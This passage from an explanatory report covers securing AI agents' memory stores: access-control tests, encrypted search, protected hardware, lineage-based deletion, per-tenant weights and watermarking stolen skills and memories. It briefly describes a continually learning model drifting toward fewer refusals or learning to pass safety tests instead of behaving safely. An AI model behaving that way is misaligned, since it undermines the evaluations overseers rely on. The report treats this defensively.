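Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether MemClaw, a commercial memory service their group built, keeps a record of where entries came from. They wrote 50 chains of four entries, each marked as coming from the one before, and could trace every chain back to the right writers. The researchers' software recorded each link, but real agents may combine several entries without recording where the result came from.

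### Splitting the store and restricting searches

An agent should have access only to the parts of a store that it needs, which can also improve its performance. Hu and colleagues tested four models on following coding instructions over many sessions. Sharing users' personal preferences as well as their lessons led to lower scores for all four models than sharing only the lessons. Gemma 4's score dropped from 57.6 to 50.1 out of 100.

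*CoMemBench* (2026) shows the risk of not dividing a store. On programming tasks, agents that searched one common memory scored 90.8 for having the information they needed, but only 73.9 for keeping information within the task it belonged to.

Within each part, the service still has to decide which entries each person may see. *GateMem* (2026) tested this in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, where people with different roles wrote to one memory and then asked it questions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4. An access failure means the assistant revealed something the person wasn't allowed to know, or didn't restrict its answer when it should have.

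| How the assistant used the memory | Hospital: proper requests answered (%) | Hospital: access failures (%) | Office: proper requests answered (%) | Office: access failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 33.9 |
| Searched it | 64.8 | 25.0 | 74.0 | 29.8 |
| Searched it with access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 76.0 | 19.9 |

Adding access rules to the search more than halved access failures in the hospital, but it also cut useful answers by over 40%. In the office, it cut failures by a third without reducing useful answers. None of these methods would be safe enough for a dangerous store.

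In all three, a model still made the final decision about what to reveal. Ordinary software can remove forbidden entries before the model sees them, but it has to do so on every route into the store. Margalit and colleagues tested this with 24 agents in four groups, all belonging to one tenant. When an agent asked for an entry by its ID number, MemClaw identified the agent correctly but didn't check whether it was allowed to read that entry. The company fixed this the next day, and in a new test MemClaw blocked all 36 improper requests.

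Searches also leaked entries that the agent wasn't supposed to see, in 72 of 164 cases where they should have found nothing. This rate may overstate the problem, because the searches used a key with access to the whole tenant, and a separate test of 80 searches found no leaks. The researchers didn't test whether one tenant could read another's entries, which is the more important question for a service with many customers.

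An owner should therefore test every route separately, including searches, direct requests, exports and administrators' tools.

### Encrypted search

If each tenant has its own encryption key, an intruder who steals one key can't read the other stores. But a service normally has to decrypt a store to search it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server compute on encrypted data, so the company that hosts the database never sees the text.

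The drawback of encrypted search is that it is slow. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) cut the time for one encrypted retrieval test from 4.6 hours to 17.5 minutes, but ordinary search was still much faster. *PRAG* (2026) reports far shorter times for searching 100,000 items. The search took about 1.3 seconds when the server did all the work, and 7.9 seconds when the user's computer helped to rank the results more accurately. An agent that takes minutes over each task could tolerate either delay.

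Encrypted search protects the store from whoever hosts the database, but not from whoever runs the model.

### Protected hardware

Protected hardware can close that gap. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that even the machine's own operating system can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent systems:

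1. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that the host never has.
2. The hardware also encrypts the connections between the processor and the graphics chips that run the model.
3. The customer checks signed reports of the hardware and software, a step called attestation.
4. The graphics chip releases its session keys only if the reports are valid.

This protects prompts while the model runs, including any memories and skills in them. It could have helped against the intruders that Dragos found inside companies that run models for others, provided the intruders controlled the host but not the software inside the protected area.

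*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a modest slowdown of less than 10% on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the slowdown shrank when the chip handled more requests at once. The test used Llama 2 7B, a small and old model.

Besides running a model on its memories, an agent writes, stores and searches them. *MemTrust* (2026) found no earlier system that did all three entirely inside protected hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, adds that research on protected inference covers agents' memory only indirectly, and that shielding only part of a model to save time can badly weaken security. No hardware can prevent an agent from repeating a secret to someone who is allowed to use the agent.

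### Deleting everything that came from an entry

When an owner wants to remove a lesson from a store, deleting the original entry is rarely enough, because the agent may have used it to write summaries and other notes. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that several memory systems have no way to remove even the original entry when a user asks in conversation. ChatGPT users can delete memories, chats and files, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that these are separate operations.

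*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent her door code. The agent includes the code in a summary of the day and later uses the summary to write a profile. When she asks the agent to forget her message, the code remains in the summary and profile, and possibly in last night's backup. The researchers also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

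One remedy is to record where each entry came from and delete everything that depends on it, which *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes. That still leaves old backups. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, makes the derived entries unreadable wherever they are:

1. Each original entry gets an encryption key calculated from a master secret.
2. When the agent writes a new entry, Linera calculates its key from the keys of everything the agent could see at the time.
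3. To forget an original entry, Linera alters the master secret so that it can never produce that entry's key again.

The key for a new entry is k = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, s), where k₁ to kₘ are the keys of the entries the agent could see, s is a value specific to the new entry, and H is a function that mixes them irreversibly. If any of those keys is gone, nobody can calculate k, so Linera doesn't have to find the derived entries or their backups.

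The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten conversations, had a small Qwen model write the memories, and then asked each system to forget the secrets. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

Linera also destroys harmless entries, because it counts everything the agent could see as a source. If an agent writes an entry after reading f messages, and users later delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about:

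(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from windows of four messages. The agent also gave better answers with the shorter windows. It can rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain, but this takes another model call for each affected session or window.

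Even this method can't remove a fact that the model already knew or that the user repeated in another message. It also has no effect on a readable copy that someone took before the deletion.

### When every copy has different weights

Deleting a lesson is harder still when it is stored in a model's weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them.

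Safety testing mostly assumes that people use the same model the testers examined. The Oxford piece describes how a coding assistant's test results could go out of date if it keeps learning. The assistant might pick up attack techniques from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It might also learn that people who argue with a refusal usually have good reasons, and gradually refuse less often.

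*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) points out that if models can continually learn, there could be at least as many models as users. A model in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might slowly gain a dangerous ability without anyone intending it. Rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute could miss it. Control of the model would also move from its developer to users, who usually know much less about testing it.

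Widely used products have mostly avoided this problem so far. Even Cursor gives all of Composer's users the same tested version. If companies do start to give each tenant its own changing weights, every copy will need:

- **A record of origin:** the base model, the data behind each update, and the test results. After a theft, this would help the owner work out what the stolen copy could do.
- **Its own access limits:** one tenant's copy may contain that tenant's secrets, so no other tenant should be able to run it. A copy that has gained a dangerous ability needs stronger protection than the rest.
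- **A way back:** an earlier version that the operator can restore if an update goes wrong.

Keeping earlier versions creates more copies to steal and takes a lot of space. Giving each of a thousand tenants a full copy of a two-terabyte model would take two petabytes, before counting earlier versions. Giving each tenant an adapter 1% of the model's size would take only 20 terabytes, but each adapter would be easier to steal. Restoring an earlier version also discards everything useful the model has learned since, whereas the owner of a text store can delete a single entry.

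#### Knowing when to test again

Testing every copy after every update would be very expensive. The Oxford piece suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and testing it again when it passes the limit. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of drift between versions t and t + 1:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a request and g is what the system does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. If the system treats 30 out of 1,000 test requests differently after an update, D is 3%.

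This measure would miss some of the most worrying changes. If the old version answered a hacking question badly and the new one answers it well, D doesn't change, because both count as answering. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers as well.

A model that learns from the tests may learn to pass them rather than to behave safely. The owner can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then deleting the copy.

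A simpler approach is to keep most learning in text. Abbas and colleagues suggest first saving new information outside the model, seeing how the system uses it, and then training the model only on what proves stable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes another possibility, in which companies keep agents with unlimited, unreadable weight updates mostly in-house and give the public tested snapshots. It presents this as plausible but uncertain if neither open-source competition nor regulation pushes companies the other way. This arrangement would leave far fewer changing copies to protect, although the internal ones would be very attractive to thieves.

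### Detecting a stolen store

An owner may not notice a theft, because the original store is still there. Planted entries can help reveal it. These can be fake passwords, like the ones Dragos used to find its intruders, or fake facts that might later turn up in another company's answers. The owner has to choose fake facts that won't mislead their own agents.

A thief may find and remove planted entries, so the owner can also watermark the rest of the text by using certain words slightly more often than usual. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines this kind of watermark with invented entries. In some tests, thieves could defeat either method alone, but the combination still detected copying after partial rewording.

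#### Watermarks in skills and memories

Skill copying is already common. *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that nearly 7,000 of 47,094 skills in a public registry were exact copies published under another author's name.

Their own method gives each buyer a slightly different copy of a skill. Each copy contains instructions that normally do nothing. When the owner sends a request with a secret phrase, the agent replies with a short record whose wording identifies the buyer. One buyer's copy might produce "ledger" where another's produces "registry". The owner also sends requests with a false phrase to check that the response isn't a coincidence.

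SkillCODER correctly verified ownership 99.2% of the time and identified the right buyer 99.3% of the time. Verification still succeeded at least 86.4% of the time when an attacker knew the method or up to three buyers compared their copies. But its watermark lowered the average task score on open-source models by 9.8 points out of 100, a large drop for a skill that someone buys to improve performance.

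*MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) marks an agent's memory to identify its owner. When an agent saves a fact, it often has several equally good options, such as "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk". MemMark uses a secret key to choose between them, and the pattern of choices carries a 40-bit code that identifies the owner. The researchers recovered the full code from a copy of the memory alone, while a wrong key matched only 15% of it. Marking the memory hardly changed question-answering scores on average.

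Editing the memory weakened the mark. MemMark recovered about 90% of the code on average after the lightest of three levels of editing, and 47% after the heaviest. The check also needs data that MemMark saves beside each entry, which a thief who copied only the text would probably leave behind.

#### How many marks an owner needs

Suppose an owner gives 1,000 customers copies that differ in 20 places, with one of two wordings chosen at random in each place. The chance that two given customers' copies match in all 20 places is about one in a million. But a thief may change a few words, so the owner might accept at least 18 matches out of 20. An innocent customer's copy then has a 0.02% chance of matching the stolen one, and the chance that at least one of the other 999 customers' copies matches is about 18%. With 40 places and a threshold of 36 matches, that 18% falls to about 0.01%.

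These tests are better suited to commercial theft than to proliferation. SkillCODER requires a suspect service that the owner can query, and MemMark requires a copy of the stolen memory. The owner is likely to have neither if someone uses a stolen hacking skill in private. Planted passwords are more useful in that case, because a thief may reveal the theft by trying one.

### Responding to a theft

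The owner should first disable whatever the thief can still use by replacing every password, access key and token in the store, including any in old logs, and cutting off the account or machine the thief used. If all tenants run the same software, the owner should assume the thief can get into the other stores until someone has found and fixed the flaw.

After a theft, a record of what the store contained lets the owner respond much faster. If the store included information about undisclosed software flaws, the owner should tell the software makers immediately, starting with flaws that have a working attack. Until a fix is ready, users may be able to turn off the affected feature. These steps make the stolen information less useful, although machines that nobody updates will remain vulnerable.

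After a theft, the owner can't get the information back. Changing an encryption key helps only if the thief has encrypted files and not the old key. Closing an account prevents further requests, but the customer keeps whatever the service has already sent. Takedown notices may remove public copies but not private ones. If another model has already trained on stolen records, deleting the records won't remove what it learned.

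An institution that loses a restricted laboratory protocol can only warn the authorities and the suppliers of the materials and equipment the protocol requires, because it has no fix to release.
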